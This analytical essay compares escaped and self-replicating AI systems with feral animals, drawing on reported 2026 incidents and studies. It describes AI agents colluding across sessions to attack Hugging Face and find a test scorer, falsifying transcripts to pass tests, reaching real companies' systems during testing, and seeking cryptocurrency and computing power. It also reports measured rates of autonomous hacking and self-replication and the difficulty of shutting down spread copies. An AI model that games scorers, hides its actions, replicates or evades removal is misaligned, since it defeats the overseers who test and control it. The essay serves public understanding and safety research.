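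The comparison draws attention to the environment an escaped system enters. Large companies can defend their computers, but schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to fix known weaknesses, according to Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026). Aguirre also argues against relying on a model's good training, since anyone who has its parameters can train the safety features away. Doing this to Meta's Llama 2 cost about $200 in server fees. By contrast, natural selection takes generations to remove a breeder's work from a feral herd.

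But his comparison makes it easy to forget that people make AI. Nobody designed the cane toad, so nobody could have designed a safer one. In Aguirre's account, people build the AI, publish it or fail to guard it, and may rent it the computers it runs on. The two comparisons are compatible, since feral pigs are also an invasive species, and either could support his prediction that AGI would be very hard to eradicate. The feral comparison adds that people can change a domesticated animal or an AI system before it escapes.

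### Where animals are a poor guide

A sow takes months to produce piglets, and each one differs from her. A computer can copy a model's parameters exactly, and a fast network can move them quickly. Copying between cheap household devices would be slower. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from the AI developer Anthropic, estimates that the number of copies in such a system might double within days. If it doubled every three days and never ran out of vulnerable devices, one copy would become a million in about two months. Even at the very fast rate sometimes claimed for feral pigs, doubling every four months, the same growth would take nearly seven years.

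Goats on a deserted island find their own food, but an AI system needs computers that people power and repair. Lord and colleagues define domestication by this kind of dependence, so under their definition no AI system could go feral until machines could keep the power on without people.

A developer can also retrain a model within weeks, whereas a farmer needs generations to change a herd. But the developer can retrain only the copies it controls, so this difference largely disappears once somebody else is running the model. Planning is a more lasting difference. Goats learned to hide from helicopters, but they could not divide up the work of finding out how the hunters operated, as AI agents did with their testers in July 2026.

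Biologists could measure more than 40 generations of feral mink in Poland. No AI system has a comparable history, so the evidence on AI comes from laboratory tests and from incidents in which agents did only part of what a feral population has to do.

### Getting out

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a test of hacking skills using tens of thousands of AI agents that were meant to work in isolation. A mistake in the test made some of their tasks impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been looking for information about the test's automated scorer so that they could get passing scores on tasks they could not complete.

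The agents reached another company's computers but were still sessions that OpenAI had launched, much like a dog that gets through a fence but still depends on its owner for food. Their activity wound down after many of these sessions ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish.

METR's account is the most independent one available, but its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. To read more than a thousand very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

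Anthropic's models got out without having to break through a barrier. The company had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error left them connected, and they treated real companies' systems as part of the exercise, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Their escape resembles that of Kerr's bees, which left after a visitor reportedly removed the queen excluders from their hives.

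Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Anthropic's model Claude reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but Claude could have missed every example of any kind of misbehaviour it tends to overlook.

Swarmchasers, a group of outside researchers who mostly met at a hackathon, discovered the next case. They recorded 2,818 attempts by agents on Tencent's cloud to get information from Amap, a map service owned by Alibaba, between 28 September and 8 October. The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports that most attempts failed and that the researchers found no breach of Amap's main safeguards. A typical task was to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. Tencent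 said the agents were part of its evaluations of other companies' models, and that it had found no deliberate targeting or coordination.

The Swarmchasers researchers think there are probably other fleets that haven't been discovered, according to Mint. If so, a count of disclosed incidents understates the problem, as the official figures for escaped salmon probably do.

### Finding resources

An escaped AI system would need computing power, and probably money to pay for it. In one of the Anthropic incidents, a model called Mythos 5 spent hours trying to create accounts and find cryptocurrency, according to *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026). In a December 2025 study, scientists linked with Alibaba said that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission (Live Science, *AI self-replication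 hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*).

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the skills that autonomous replication would require with a set of tasks called RepliBench. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for the five best models in the third quarter of 2025. Models did well at obtaining computing power and worse at copying themselves onto it and staying there. Several of these skills were improving, but only in controlled, simplified settings, where simulations often replaced services such as payment processors and cloud providers. The tests also cover each skill separately, so a model that passes them all might still be unable to combine the skills, though one that fails any of them probably cannot replicate by itself.

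John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Gulf News that an AI takeover of the internet is unlikely soon because the most capable models need massive data centres, and few places could host them. Zhou and Freeman looked at small models instead, and ran one with 26 billion parameters on 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, according to Saxton (2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). At that speed, a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes.

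Smaller models run on cheaper machines but make more mistakes. Saxton ran a one-billion-parameter model on his home computer and gave it three devices to control. It reported switching on a garage light that did not exist. Escaped AI therefore faces a trade-off between ability and the number of machines it can run on, and Thickstun is right about the most capable models. The limit will weaken if small models continue to improve.

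### Reproducing

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether models could break into vulnerable computers on a test network and set up a working copy of a model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and the later Opus 4.6 in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 0% and GPT-5.4 in 33%.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were copying Qwen, a model whose parameters anyone can download. They did not copy themselves, which would have required their own parameters. The larger Qwen model copied itself in 6 to 19% of attempts and a smaller one in 33%, and the copies could make further copies.

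A feral population lasts only if births at least match deaths, and the same is true of AI systems that copy themselves. At a success rate of 33%, a copy needs about three attempts to replace itself. If defenders shut each copy down after two attempts, 100 copies would produce 66, then 44, and eventually none. If each copy managed ten attempts, 100 would produce 330. Real computers are often harder to break into than test machines, so a copy would probably need more attempts to replace itself.

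Zhou and Freeman tested how AI models spread across eight simulated Android devices. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials, but the researchers had left the devices without a password check and describe the result as an upper bound. The more capable models also needed separate computing infrastructure, according to Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI* (2026), so they could not have run on the devices they reached. Small models can do many of the steps but make mistakes when doing them all in sequence. Zhou and Freeman write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator," but think small models could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the past rate.

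### Inheriting variation

Exact copies of an AI system have no inherited differences for natural selection to act on, and a defence that works against one should work against the others. But Müller and colleagues point out that copies can still pass on what they learn. In one of Anthropic's tests, copies of a small Qwen model read notes that earlier copies had left, and their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*.

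The improvement came from learning and does not by itself demonstrate natural selection, which would require copies with better notes to spread faster than the rest. Agents can also pass on mistakes through their notes. The agents at OpenAI worked out within hours how to produce the answers their test required, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they got them. They passed this assumption on to new arrivals, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round the supposed check. METR understands that OpenAI never had such a check.

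### Resisting removal

The OpenAI agents also tried to hide their actions. METR found that they had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. They did this to pass the test, though, and there is no sign they were trying to keep themselves running. According to The Indian Express, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that people could still intervene.

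An AI system that ran on outside computers would be harder to stop. Aguirre told Gulf News that nobody could unplug it if it paid for its own service, or if whoever was paying did not know it was there. The hosting company still could, if it noticed. Zhou and Freeman warn that a system spread over household devices would have no central point to shut off. The company recommends better device security, watching for unusual network traffic and isolating infected machines.

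These measures might remove copies faster than they multiply, but eradication also requires that no new ones arrive. That condition is the hardest to meet for a model that anyone can download, because one person could run it again after a successful clean-up, just as Galápagos fishermen reintroduced goats.

### Did the agents go rogue?

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do", that the security around them was extremely lax, and that they communicated because training had rewarded it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the Hugging Face attack negligence. But one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called it "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

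Part of the disagreement is about the word "rogue". Swarmchasers calls an agent rogue if it acts outside its intended scope or completes a task in an unintended way, which describes all of these incidents. Other people use the word to mean that a system has aims of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is little evidence of that so far, because the agents were still trying to complete the tasks they had been given. But they have revised some of their earlier views, because companies have neglected basic controls and agents have become better at exploiting weak ones.

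Nobody has yet publicly established what the training rewarded. METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, so Misra's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Even if he is right, the agents were not necessarily under control. The cats on Marion Island killed petrels by hunting, which people had brought them there to do.

Word choice also affects who gets blamed. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Canada, told The Indian Express that companies describe AI as autonomous when the harm is spectacular and as a mere tool when it is mundane. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to be liable for what their agents do, intended or not. Norway treats salmon escapes similarly. It fined the company that ran the Vadheim farm even though nobody there meant to release the fish.

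### Open-weight models and released animals

Publishing a model's parameters resembles the Spanish practice of leaving pigs for later expeditions, because developers expect other people to find the models useful and cannot recall them. GLM-5.2, the model that spread across the simulated devices, is free to download. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, it finds software bugs about as well as Mythos, whose use Anthropic restricts. AISI estimated that open models were about four to eight months behind the best closed ones, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Even if a developer keeps a capable model closed, an open model may therefore match it in less than a year.

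The Hampshire mink release is a weaker parallel to publishing an AI model. The activists wanted to free the animals, whereas a developer that publishes a model wants people to use it. Many of the released mink died or went back to the farm. Feral mink may die out once escapes stop, but a published model could sit unused on a disk for decades and still work.

The comparison with animals fails mainly because a published model does nothing until somebody runs it, whereas a released pig looks for food and a mate on its own. A download is closer to a frozen embryo, which needs someone to thaw it and a mother to carry it. The number of downloads is therefore a poor measure of release effort. A better measure would be the number of people who run a model with the means to copy itself.

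Open release also has a benefit that a mink release lacks, which is that anyone can study the parameters. This let Palisade Research, in the tests by Air and colleagues, and Anthropic use other developers' models to measure how close AI is to replicating itself. Such measurements help defenders prepare, but they do not make a dangerous model easier to withdraw.

### Matches and mismatches

| Feature | Feral animals | AI systems | How well feral animals fit |
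|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | People bred them from wild ancestors | People built them; no wild ancestor | Better than wild invaders, but loosely |
| Breeding or training record | Often partial | Detailed, but mostly private | Well |
| Life among people | Many species depend on it or seek it out | Developers train agents for it | Well |
| Getting out | Broken fences, human error, deliberate release | Agents reached outside systems while OpenAI or Anthropic still ran them | Partly; closer to free-roaming animals |
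| Resources | Food they find themselves | Computers and power that people supply | Poorly |
| Reproduction | Months to years | Possibly days; shown only in simplified tests | Poorly |
| Inheritance | Genes, which vary | Exact copies, plus notes that later copies can read | Poorly |
| Planning | Individuals learn to avoid hunters | Hundreds of agents divided up work | Poorly |
| Makers' power to change them | Slow, and lost on escape | Fast, but lost over copies that others run | Well only after an escape |
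| Deliberate release | Pigs, goats and mink act on their own at once | Open-weight models need someone to run them | Partly |
| Human defenders | Strong for horses and cats | Predicted, not yet seen for an escaped system | Untested |
| Removal | Survivors hide, and people bring in more | No escaped population to remove; anyone can restart a published model | Well for reintroduction, otherwise untested |
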